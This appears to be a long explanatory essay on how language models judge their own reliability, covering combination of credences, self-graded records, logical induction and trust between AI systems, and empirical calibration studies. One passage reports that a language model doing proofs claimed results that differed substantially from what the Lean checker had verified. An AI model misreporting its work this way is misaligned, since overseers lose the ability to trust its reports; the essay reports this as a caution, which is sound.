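Counting a prior twice exaggerates it in whichever direction it already leans. If only 40% of such claims were true, two independent reports of 0.75 should combine to 0.931, because the evidence behind each would have had to raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.75. Multiplying their odds would still give 0.90, which is too low.

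Our model's prior is about 0.76, so two calibrated reports of 0.75 with independent errors should lower the credence to 0.74. Multiplying the two reports' odds instead gives 0.90, and the entire increase comes from counting the model's general accuracy twice.

When the reports share a prior and have correlated errors, we can make both adjustments. We subtract the prior log-odds from each report's log-odds, add the differences, divide the sum by 1 + r, and add the prior log-odds back once. For two reports of 0.75, a prior of 0.60, and r = 0.8, this gives 0.764.

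### Learning a self-assessment from the record

A self-assessment can also share information with the calibration record. The formula for combining them treats the self-assessment as a second, small record, which is reasonable only if the model made it without seeing the scores. Suppose the model's original self-assessment is 0.85 and counts as 20 scored answers, 17 right and 3 wrong. The model then sees that only 5 of its last 10 answers were right. Combining the two gives (17 + 5)/30, or 0.733.

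If someone now asks the model how reliable it is, it may well answer 0.733. If they then combine that answer with the same 10 scores, they will get (22 + 5)/40, or 0.675. This estimate is too low because they have counted the bad run twice. Counting a lucky run twice would have made it too high.

With a long record, the double counting may not change the estimate, but it still makes it too certain. Suppose the model has learned from 100 scored answers, 75 of them right, that its accuracy is 75%. If someone counts this self-assessment as another 100 answers, the combined estimate stays at 75%, and the model's credence in the treaty's date doesn't change either. But the estimate now appears to rest on 200 answers, so its apparent standard error falls from about 4.3 points to 3.1.

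The false certainty makes the estimate move too little when new scores arrive. If 45 of the next 50 answers are right, the estimate should rise to (75 + 45)/150, or 0.80. The person who counted the record twice will get only (150 + 45)/250, or 0.78, because the old scores count double.

The simplest precaution is to ask for the self-assessment before the model sees its scores, or to weigh it against answers whose scores the model hasn't seen. If it is too late for either, the shared scores can be subtracted, as long as we know which they were. Subtracting 5 right answers out of 10 from the 22 out of 30 leaves the original 17 out of 20.

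### What does each estimate add?

The way to avoid all of these mistakes is to ask what each estimate adds, given the others. An estimate B adds nothing to an estimate A if

C(q | A = a and B = b) = C(q | A = a)

for all values a and b that can occur together. The model's corrected credence adds nothing to its stated credence in this sense, because the curve computes one from the other. The same is true of a second reading that copies the first, and of a self-assessment that only repeats the record.

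One can test this directly on a scored record by checking whether, among answers with the same value of A, more are right when B is high. Suppose the model stated 400 answers at 0.90 and, when asked again, gave at least 0.90 to 200 of them. Of those 200, 154 (77%) were right, and of the other 200, 146 (73%) were right. A difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance with this many answers. Even if it is real, the second reading adds very little and doesn't justify the 0.90 that comes from treating the readings as independent.

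How much an estimate adds can depend on which other estimates are available. A model's self-assessment might look useful because it is lower for questions about dates, where the model does worse. But if the calibration record already gives separate figures for dates, the self-assessment may add nothing.

Evidence that led to a credence should not be counted again in support of it. Roush gives the example of you and a friend splitting a restaurant bill evenly. You calculate that each share is $45, and your friend calculates $43. Each of you is 90% confident, and you consider your friend as reliable as yourself. Roush points out that you can't use your own calculation to break the tie, because your 90% confidence already reflects it and you would be counting it twice.

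Your friend's answer, on the other hand, adds a good deal to yours. If each of you is right 75% of the time when 90% confident, you can't use 0.75 for both answers, since at most one of them is correct. Roush concludes that you need more information to determine a definite credence. For example, you might know that your errors are independent and that you never make the same mistake. You would then both be right 56.25% of the time and disagree the other 43.75%. You alone would be right 18.75% of the time, which is 43% of the disagreements. Your credence in $45 should therefore be 0.43, the same as in $43, with 0.14 left for both being wrong.

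## Can a model justify trust in itself without an outside check?

Somebody has to score the model's answers to find out how much an estimate adds. If nobody does, the model might try to score them itself. Suppose it has given 100 answers with 0.90 confidence, and 75 of them are right, though it doesn't know this. If it reviews each question, still believes its answer, and marks it correct, its record will show 100 right answers out of 100.

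If the model treats this as a real record and counts its self-assessment of 0.85 as 20 scored answers, its estimated reliability rises to (17 + 100)/120, or 0.975. Stating 0.975 instead of 0.90 would worsen its average Brier score from 0.210 to 0.238.

Bootstrapping is the circular reasoning that would let Anton conclude from his own answers that the mushrooms never affected him. In Jonathan Vogel's standard example, from 2000, a driver named Roxanne has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. Each day she reads the gauge, believes the reading, and counts it as correct. After ten days she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record.

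### What is wrong with a self-graded record

The model's first mistake is to round its credences up. If it has credence 0.90 in each of 100 answers, it should expect about 90 to be right. If it also thinks its errors are independent, its credence that all 100 are right should be about 1 in 38,000.

But a more careful record, in which the model gives each answer a mark of 0.90, would be no better as evidence. The model gives right and wrong answers the same mark, so the mark doesn't change the odds that an answer is right.

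The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Christensen, White and Horowitz for the point that someone who keeps trusting their judgement despite evidence against it could build up a record like this. White's version of calibrationism requires an estimate of reliability that doesn't depend on the belief in question, so the model can't use its belief that the answer is 1648 to show that it answered correctly. Christensen's Independence principle has a similar effect because it sets aside the reasoning behind the answer.

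Horowitz objects to an earlier step, staying confident in a conclusion while doubting that one's evidence supports it. Suppose the pilot who may be short of oxygen stays confident that she has enough fuel, but thinks her evidence doesn't support this. She must then conclude that her belief is true only by luck. If hypoxia made her misread the evidence, she should even be glad it did, because reading the evidence correctly would have led her to a false belief.

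A calibration rule prevents a doctor from crediting himself with a perfect record by assuming each of his diagnoses is correct. If he has evidence that he is right only 60% of the time, he should have credence 0.6 in each diagnosis. After 100 patients, he should expect to have been right about 60 times, which matches the rate he started with.

A model might change its mind when it rechecks its answers. Suppose it rechecks 400 answers, of which 300 are right, and passes 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones. It passes 285 + 85 = 370 answers, so it grades itself as 92.5% accurate when its real accuracy is 75%. The recheck does help to sort the answers, since only half of the 30 it rejects are right, compared with 75% of all the answers. But the model can't find out that the recheck helps without knowing which answers were right.

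Checking for contradictions can show that a model is unreliable. If it answers 100 questions twice and gives incompatible answers to 30 of them, at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 85%. But no such check can establish a minimum accuracy, because a model could give the same wrong answer both times to every question.

### Starting with no evidence about oneself

The doctor avoids bootstrapping because he has evidence that he is unreliable. Evidential Calibration is the principle that ties a person's credence in what the evidence favours to their expected reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is less clear whether this principle also prevents bootstrapping by someone who starts with no evidence about their reliability. The principle requires an expected reliability, and this person has nothing to base one on.

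One option is to treat complete ignorance as a reliability of 0.5 on yes-or-no questions, but then nobody could believe anything until someone else had tested them. The other option is to let the model start with the credences its evidence seems to support. If the model knows it has a credence of 0.90 in each of a set of answers, coherence commits it to expecting 90% of them to be right. No test results support that figure yet, though the model hasn't relied on a fake record to get it.

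A model that counts its own marks as data becomes too certain of its estimate, just as it would if it counted a real record twice. Suppose it starts with an expected reliability of 0.90, weighted as two scored answers, then marks 90 of 100 of its own answers correct. If someone else then scores 20 answers and finds 15 right, the estimate should fall to (1.8 + 15)/22, or 0.764. With the self-graded answers included, it falls only to (91.8 + 15)/122, or 0.875.

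So a calibration rule must also count a mark as data only if the mark would tend to be different for a wrong answer. This condition prevents bootstrapping even for a model with no history, but it does not settle whether the model was entitled to its initial 0.90.

### Proving one's own reliability

Löb's theorem limits how far a model could justify trust in itself by proving that its reasoning is sound, instead of inferring this from a record. The theorem applies to formal systems with enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if q is provable in this system, then q is true", it can already prove q. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

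In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain that this was a serious obstacle to designing agents that keep their properties over time and must prove that their actions meet some standard. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

But ordinary probability theory isn't enough for such an agent, because it assumes that reasoning takes no time. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a coherent credence function must assign both probability 1. Yet someone who hasn't calculated the digit is reasonably unsure about it. Philosophers and mathematicians call this logical uncertainty, and it is part of the pilot's doubt about what her gauge readings imply.

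### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes credences of this kind as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence is a stock worth $1 if true and nothing if false, so a credence of 0.90 is a price of 90 cents. A separate process proves theorems and publishes them day by day. Traders buy and sell at the day's prices, using any strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time (the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days). The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

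This condition rules out persistent overconfidence. Suppose the market keeps pricing some easily recognised kind of sentence at 90 cents, but only 75% of these sentences are true. A trader who sells 100 shares receives $90 and eventually pays out $75, for a profit of $15. The trader could repeat this forever if the mispricing continued, so the market must correct its prices, much as a model corrects its stated credences from a calibration record.

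The correction depends on how soon after each bet the truth of the sentence becomes known. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average gap between price and truth shrinks to zero if the delay is short enough. If the delay may be much longer, they prove only that the average gap keeps returning close to zero, and it could grow again in between.

A logical inductor therefore has a check on its credences. The process that proves theorems serves the same purpose as the person who scores the model's answers, and the inductor's confidence in a false sentence can't make that process prove it.

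Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm for running such a market. Each day it combines all the strategies so far into one trader and looks for prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing. A theorem about continuous functions guarantees that such prices exist if the trader's orders change smoothly with the prices. The algorithm limits the gain on day n to 1/2ⁿ dollars, so the total never reaches $1.

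### Trusting one's later credences

Let Pₙ be the inductor's credence function on day n, let f(n) be a later day, and let φ be a sentence. The self-trust theorem says, roughly, that

Pₙ(φ | P_f(n)(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero as n grows". So the inductor's current credence in φ, conditional on its later credence in φ being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if its current unconditional credence in φ is low.

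The exact theorem replaces the condition with a quantity I that is 0 when the later credence is at or below p and rises smoothly to 1 just above it. If T is 1 when φ is true and 0 when it is false, and Eₙ is the inductor's estimate on day n, then

Eₙ(T × I) ≳ p × Eₙ(I).

This is because a violation would let a trader make money. Suppose that, for a threshold of 0.95, the inductor estimates I at 0.20 but T × I at only 0.10.

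1. A trader buys one share of T × I for 10 cents and sells 0.95 of a share of I for 19 cents, which leaves 9 cents in hand.
2. If the later credence turns out to be at or below 0.95, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 9 cents.
3. If the later credence is well above 0.95, I is 1. The trader owes 95 cents on the second sale, but can sell a share of φ that day for more than 95 cents. If φ is true, the share of T × I covers that sale, and if φ is false, the sale costs nothing.
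4. Just above 0.95, the trader sells a fraction of a share of φ equal to I, and the same calculation applies.

The trader gains at least 9 cents each time. Repeating this on one sentence after another would bring unlimited profits, so the inductor must eventually stop making such estimates.

This has the same form as Total Trust, with the later self as the expert and the truth of φ as the quantity. A related theorem covers other quantities between 0 and 1. But Total Trust holds exactly and for every quantity, whereas these theorems hold approximately, in the long run, for sequences of sentences or quantities that a computer can list efficiently. Dorst and colleagues' proof that trust justifies delegation assumes finitely many possible worlds, so it doesn't automatically apply here.

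The theorem also does not cover a later self whose judgement has deteriorated, because the later credences come from the same market after more theorems and more trading. After further training, a language model may not have this relationship to its earlier version.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives no bound for any particular day. One could replace the inductor's credences on the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and it would still be a logical inductor. The theorem therefore can't help a user decide whether to rely on an answer today. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and that its guarantees converge slowly.

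The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the later credence will be close to the truth. Some sentences never get proved or refuted. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would only predict what is provable. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares in every assignment of truth values that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. One share of a sentence and one share of its negation are together worth $1 in every such assignment, so their prices must approach a total of $1 even if the sentence is never proved or refuted.

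This constrains the two prices together but doesn't determine either one. For example, if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency. The inductor's credence that there is no contradiction approaches 1 for proofs of any length it can compute, but its credence in "these axioms are consistent" never approaches 1. It can't approach 0 either, because a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares, each of which might be worth $1.

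The inductor still trusts its later credences about such sentences, though no theorem will ever show whether they have improved. Its credences about the treaty's date can't be checked either, unless someone gives it historical facts as well as theorems.

### Claims about one's own credence

Some propositions are true or false because of the credence one has in them. An example is the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below one half", which is true if the model's credence is 0.4 and false if it is 0.6. The model is an anti-expert about this sentence whatever its credence. A coherent model that knew its credence exactly would also know whether the sentence was true, so its credence would have to be 1 or 0, but a credence of 1 makes the sentence false and a credence of 0 makes it true.

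A logical inductor avoids the contradiction because its knowledge of its own credences is slightly imprecise. It learns whether a credence lies in a given range, unless the credence is very close to the edge. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of sentences, one per day, each true exactly when the inductor's credence in it that day is below one half. They prove that the inductor's credence in these sentences approaches one half. The credence acts as a market price, and traders buy when it is below 50 cents and sell when it is above. This pushes the price so close to 50 cents that they can't tell which side it will fall on.

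If the sentences read "below 80%" instead, the credence approaches 0.80, and the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80%. When 80% of the sentences are true, a credence of 0.80 gets an average Brier score of 0.16. But someone who could read the exact credence on the day would know whether each sentence was true and could score 0. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who could tell you whether such a claim about your own credence was true when you couldn't.

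These sentences also show why the self-trust theorem needs a smooth threshold. Let φ be the sentence that the inductor's later credence in φ will be below one half. If the inductor supposes that this credence will be exactly one half, φ must be false, so its present credence in φ on that supposition should be near 0. If it supposes only that the later credence will be extremely close to one half, its present credence on that supposition should be about one half. A theorem with a sharp threshold would rule out the first response, even though it is correct.

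The sentence "my credence in this sentence is above one half" has the opposite problem. A credence of 1 makes it true and a credence of 0 makes it false, so both would get a perfect score for accuracy. A scored record therefore couldn't help the model choose between them.

### When should one inductor trust another?

Abram Demski, one of the researchers behind *Understanding Trust*, is now studying trust between two different inductors. His mentor profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, describes a setup in which one inductor stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and the other for progress in AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

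An inductor's trust in its later self doesn't settle whether it should trust another inductor, whose beliefs may develop differently. If the AI's credences were available to the human market, traders could in principle bet on them, and their profits would show where the AI was worth following. But that works only for questions that eventually get an answer. Demski wants, among other things, a way to give an AI feedback on moral questions about which people are themselves uncertain, and proving more theorems is unlikely to answer those.

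In *what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 status report, Demski says his approach is to translate the results of Dorst and colleagues into logical induction, which would give a criterion for when another inductor is trustworthy. He and Anson Berns then examine particular proposals, with Berns focusing on negative results and Demski on positive ones.

They did most of the mathematics with Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, and asked it to verify the proofs in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. At the time of the report, Demski had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. He had several times found large gaps between the model's claims and what Lean had verified, and he expected to find more. He has released a folder of chat transcripts, summaries and recordings, with an incomplete draft of his own account. The claimed theorems are therefore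 best treated as conjectures for now.

Demski also lists limits that would remain even if every proof were correct. The model of decision-making is simple and ignores self-fulfilling predictions, such as the sentence that becomes true when it is given a credence of 1. It also addresses only how to choose the right goal for an AI, not whether training would produce a system that pursues that goal.

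Even accurate credences would not be enough to justify delegation. The equivalence between trust and delegation assumes that the decision uses the expert's probabilities but your own utilities. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), on which Demski's project draws, examines what happens when the AI acts on different values. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has credence 0.75 in an answer and weights the loss from a wrong answer no more than the gain from a right one. It will rely on the answer, but a user who loses four times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would do better not to.

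## How well do language models judge their own reliability?

The treaty model's 85% is invented, but real language models give similar estimates when asked, and researchers have compared many of these with scored answers. A model might be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, give estimates that match its overall accuracy, or know which tasks it is weak on, and it can have one of these abilities without the others. The evidence for the first is fairly good. Most models in recent studies lack the second, and the little evidence on the third is mixed.

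### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and asked for a letter, a justification of at most 30 words, and the probability that the letter was correct, as a whole number from 1 to 100.

In a second method, called P(True), researchers show the model an answer and ask whether it is true. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they can read off the probability of "true" without asking for a percentage.

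Both methods need an answer to judge, but a model can also forecast its success before it starts. *Blind Spots* (2026) tests models on tasks they carry out through a computer terminal. The model sees only the instructions and estimates its chance of completing the task. The researchers average five such estimates and compare the result with how often the model succeeds over repeated attempts. These forecasts can't draw on anything the model would notice while working.

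In the last method, researchers put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree, without asking it to judge its own reliability.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), the usual starting point for this research, introduced P(True). It also examined whether a model can tell from the question alone that it knows the answer. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) summarizes the 2022 paper as finding that models can sometimes predict whether their own answers are correct, but that their calibration gets worse on unfamiliar kinds of question.

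Later work found that models often lose their good calibration when they are trained to be assistants. A base model is trained only to predict text, and instruction tuning then teaches it to follow requests. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, which gives the expected calibration error. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised the calibration error by 13.1 points, and putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the error. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the error rose from about 4 points to 24. These figures are based on the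 probabilities the models gave to the four options. The instruction-tuned versions were also worse calibrated when the researchers asked for confidence explicitly.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from a model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a model whose confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 for a model that always ranks right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so the curve that halves log-odds would not change it, and a very overconfident model can still have an AUROC of 1.

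Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared three methods on 99 trivia questions. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer with a confidence, then asked separately for the probability that this answer was true, and then generated three more answers to see whether they matched. (Here P(True) was a number the model wrote, since the researchers couldn't see its internal probabilities.)

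| Model | Estimate | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek Flash | P(True) | 0.920 | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement of three samples | 0.765 | 0.057 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | P(True) | 0.959 | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement of three samples | 0.790 | 0.148 |

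For both models, the confidence stated with the answer separated right answers from wrong ones well. DeepSeek's P(True) also had a high AUROC, but it was poorly calibrated, averaging 77.6% on answers that were right 90.9% of the time. Assigning 91% to every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.083, well below P(True)'s 0.132 (lower is better).

Agreement between samples was worst at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the models often repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight.

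These figures are rough because the models made so few errors. Moving a single wrong answer from the bottom of DeepSeek's ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by 0.11. Mistakes in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because some of its correct answers are marked wrong. Before Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand, the two models seemed to be right 86% and 88% of the time instead of 91% and 92%.

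Small changes in wording also changed the estimates. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for P(True) in two other ways, once in different words and once as the probability of being wrong. The estimates changed by 4 to 8 points on average. Between 4% and 9% of them crossed 0.80, so a user who needs a credence above that threshold would have treated those answers differently.

A larger study, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), examined 3,020 attempts at forecasting questions. It compared the model's stated probability with the estimate of a probe, a small statistical model that uses the network's internal activity to predict whether the answer will be correct. The two separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.758 for the stated probability and 0.756 for the probe. But the calibration error was 9.3 points for the stated probability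 and 4.4 for the probe, because stated probabilities above 50% were too high.

A more demanding test is whether confidence tracks how hard each question is for the model. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports rank correlations between a model's confidence on a question and its chance of answering correctly. A correlation of 1 means the questions fall in the same order on both measures, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence, the correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.72 across seven sets of questions. For the other two models, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.40. So a high AUROC on trivia doesn't show that a model can sort its answers equally well in another subject.

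Judging reliability is also difficult in longer texts. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 short claims about famous people, each with a confidence, and could check 88 of them against Wikipedia. The average confidence was 92% for the true claims and 83% for the five false ones, one of which had a confidence of at least 90%. Five false claims are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but a reader who checked only claims marked below 80% would probably have missed some of them.

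### Matching the overall rate

Choi and colleagues gave eight models 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with pictures and up to ten options per question. Accuracy ranged from 27.2% to 63.5%, and all eight models were overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest gap, with an average confidence 10.1 points above its accuracy. The largest gap was 59.6 points. Because average confidence can't exceed 100%, the model with that gap was right at most 40.4% of the time.

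Their models also took a text-only test, MMLU-Pro. Answers with higher confidence were again usually more accurate, but the stated confidence was often far too high. Choi and colleagues used the confidence only to sort answers into groups, then checked a random sample from each group. With 200 checked answers in total, their estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 points for 200 answers chosen entirely at random. Sorting therefore helped, but no more than checking about 50 extra answers would have.

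Overconfidence is smaller on some other tests. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis in advance and tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident in their preferred answers and right 79% of the time.

Neither average describes a model in general. Other questions could easily give a different gap, as the results for the separate sets show.

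### When the answer seems to be the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that models overrate their own answers in particular. They showed their six instruction-tuned models an MMLU question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested two versions, which differed only in whether the answer appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had given it, or in the user's.

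The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 15.8 points when confidence was measured with P(True), 18.1 when the models stated a percentage, and 26.8 when they chose from seven phrases running from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models. With the stated percentage, it was only 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model but 35.4 for the larger Qwen3 model.

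The researchers repeated this for all four options of each question, so three quarters of the answers in the assistant's part were wrong, and most were answers the model would not have picked. The experiment shows the effect of where an answer appears in the conversation, but it is weaker evidence of how firmly a model holds on to a conclusion it has reached itself. It may also exaggerate the damage to calibration in ordinary use, because the right average confidence over all four options is 25%, and raising confidence on every option moves the average further from that figure.

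A model could reasonably have some preference for its own answers, since one that gets 70% of such questions right should trust an answer it chose more than one a stranger chose at random. But the model can see the question in both versions, so it already has whatever would lead it to choose the answer. If it also counts having given the answer as further support, it makes the same mistake as the diner who uses his own calculation of the bill to break a tie with his friend.

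The treaty model's estimate of 0.90 may therefore partly reflect who seems to have proposed 1648. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting the answer as the user's when asking for confidence improves calibration. Developers can do this, but they would then need a new calibration record for the new way of asking.

### Hard and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found it in language models too. The models they tested were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, which they answered correctly 58.6% of the time, and when judging whether ready-made answers were true or invented. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

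These tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also designed one in which only the difficulty changes. They give the model a person's sex and current age, and it guesses the age at which the person will die. It then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the real probability from United States life tables, so they don't have to wait for actual deaths or account for chance in the results.

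With a margin of one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, and the real figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they gave 80.5%, and the real figure was 92.0%. Their confidence was higher on the easier task, but it rose by 46 points when it should have risen by 82.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much less overconfident than ordinary chat models. The five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the six chat models averaged 66.5% and 52.8%. The researchers also measured how quickly overconfidence grew with difficulty. A value of 0 means overconfidence doesn't grow, and a value near 1 means the model gives about the same confidence however hard the question is. The average was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models, and Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996.

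The advantage of reasoning models may not extend to other subjects. The test has only one kind of question, and the models may have seen the public life tables in training. Chat models also gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, which limits how finely their confidence can vary.

### Knowing where one is weak

A user deciding which answers to check might want to know whether a model is less accurate on dates than on medicine. A model could rank tasks correctly by its own accuracy and still be badly calibrated. Suppose its accuracy on three tasks is 60%, 55% and 50%, and its stated confidence is 95%, 90% and 85%. The order is right, but each estimate is 35 points too high. Another model with the same accuracies might give estimates of 54%, 55% and 56%, which are off by only 4 points on average but rank the tasks in reverse order.

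Cho and colleagues tested for this ability in three small Qwen models on seven multiple-choice tasks. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its preferred option, averaged over each task. They compared this with the simpler method of scoring a few answers from the task and using the share that were right to estimate accuracy. The table gives each method's typical error in percentage points and the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy across the seven tasks.

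| Model | Error of confidence | 1 scored answer | 4 scored answers | 16 scored answers | 64 scored answers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.8 | 39.9 | 17.6 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.5 | 34.3 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.9 | 26.3 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 0.857 |

For the two Qwen3 models, four scored answers per task predicted accuracy better than the model's confidence in every answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, confidence predicted accuracy better than 16 scored answers per task but worse than 64. Since a sample's error shrinks with the square root of its size, that model's confidence was about as good a guide as 24 scored answers per task.

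Qwen3-4B was better calibrated than Qwen3-1.7B and better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 against 0.681), but its confidence ranked the tasks slightly less well (a correlation of 0.607 against 0.679). Cho and colleagues conclude that better calibration on single answers need not bring a better ranking of tasks. The invented example above shows that this is possible, but their data are weak evidence that it happened. With seven tasks, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to produce that difference in correlation, and only Qwen3.5-4B's correlation of 0.857 would be significantly different from zero by the usual test.

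The models were also small, and nobody asked them how good they were at each task. A larger model asked this directly might do better or worse. For now, scoring a handful of a model's answers on each task is the safer way to find out where it is weak.

### Is a gap enough to show overconfidence?

When a person's average confidence is higher than their accuracy, psychologists often infer that the person is more confident than their evidence justifies. Dorst (2021), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues that this doesn't follow. Calibration studies measure the person's confidence and the share of their answers that are right, but psychologists have to infer how much confidence the person's evidence supports.

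The last two can easily differ. Suppose an urn holds 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed coins, and someone will draw one coin and toss it 100 times. You should have credence 0.60 that any given toss will land heads. But the tosses will all land heads or all land tails, so you are certain to be badly calibrated. Similarly, a student whose teacher handed out an outdated geography book may be wrong about many cities without having reasoned badly about any of them.

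Dorst states two conditions under which a calibration record is evidence about rationality. Take all the answers a person gave with 80% confidence, and let R be the average confidence in those answers that the person's evidence supports. The first condition, Deference, applies the usual principle to this average, so that given that R is x, your credence in each answer is x. The second, Independence, is that once you know R, learning whether some of the answers were right doesn't change your credence in the others. The urn example violates Independence, and your knowledge of the outdated book violates Deference.

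If both hold, a poor record is evidence of irrational overconfidence. Suppose a person gave 50 answers with 80% confidence, and you start out equally confident that R is 60%, 61%, and so on up to 99%. If 70% of the answers are right, your confidence that R is below 75% should rise from 37.5% to 78%.

Now suppose you also learn that the person got only half of the whole test right. Deference fails because you now know something they didn't know when they answered. If the result leads you to expect 10 points fewer right answers than their evidence supported, then a rational person with 80% confidence would be likely to get 70%. Your credence that R was below 75% should fall to 22%, so the 70% is now evidence in the person's favour rather than against them.

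### Hard tests and rational agents

To see how large such gaps can be, Dorst simulated someone who can tell a coin's exact bias from its markings. Each coin lands on its favoured side with a probability between 50% and 100%. The coin reader always predicts the favoured side and states its exact probability. Over all the simulated tests, she is perfectly calibrated, and her confidence and accuracy both average 75%.

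But on the tests where only 60% of her predictions came true, her average confidence was 72.7%, and on those where 90% came true, it was 77%. This is the hard-easy effect, even though she makes no errors of judgement. Her confidence falls by less than her accuracy because she can see and allow for a test having more coins that are close to fair, but she can't foresee when coins will happen to land the wrong way.

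Dorst also asked 200 people which of two large American cities had more inhabitants. On the hard questions, which fewer than 75% of people got right, average confidence was 75.1% but only 45.2% of the answers were correct. On the easy ones, average confidence was 84.7% and 92.1% of the answers were correct. The perfect coin reader's results had the same pattern but didn't match the data closely. The fit improved when Dorst added random errors to her readings, though the errors it required were large enough to worry him. It improved again when he allowed for evidence that misleads a person on a whole subject, but he thought of applying that model only after seeing the results. The study therefore shows that researchers can't treat the whole gap between 75.1% confidence and 45.2% accuracy as irrationality, though it doesn't show that people are rational about cities.

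How much of this carries over to language models depends on the test. On 1,000 independent questions, chance moves a model's accuracy by less than 2 points, so it can't explain even Claude Sonnet 5's 10.1-point gap on MMMU-Pro. Misleading evidence that affects many questions at once could still explain at least part of that gap.

Dorst's defence also assumes that an overconfident person usually picks the same option as a rational person would, but with too much confidence. This is plausible for questions about cities, where a wrong answer often comes from poor information. It is much less plausible for the logic problems in Michael and colleagues' study, because each question contains everything needed to answer it, so a model that gets it wrong has reasoned badly. The model may still have had no way of knowing that it would reason badly, just as Anna had no way of knowing that she would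 misread the evidence about the two doses.

The life-expectancy test is the strongest evidence of overconfidence, because models gave 34.2% to something with a probability of 9.6%. Hidden difficulty and luck cannot explain this gap, since the difficulty is visible in the question and the comparison is with real probabilities. The gap would be reasonable only if the models had badly misleading information about how widely ages at death vary. The question is unlikely to be unfair, as the reasoning models' average confidence was close to their accuracy.

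### A stricter test

Dorst proposes that researchers choose a way to draw the test questions, simulate how far a rational test-taker would depart from calibration on questions drawn that way, and count only the departure beyond that in the real results as overconfidence. He adds that test-takers should know as much as possible about how the test was made.

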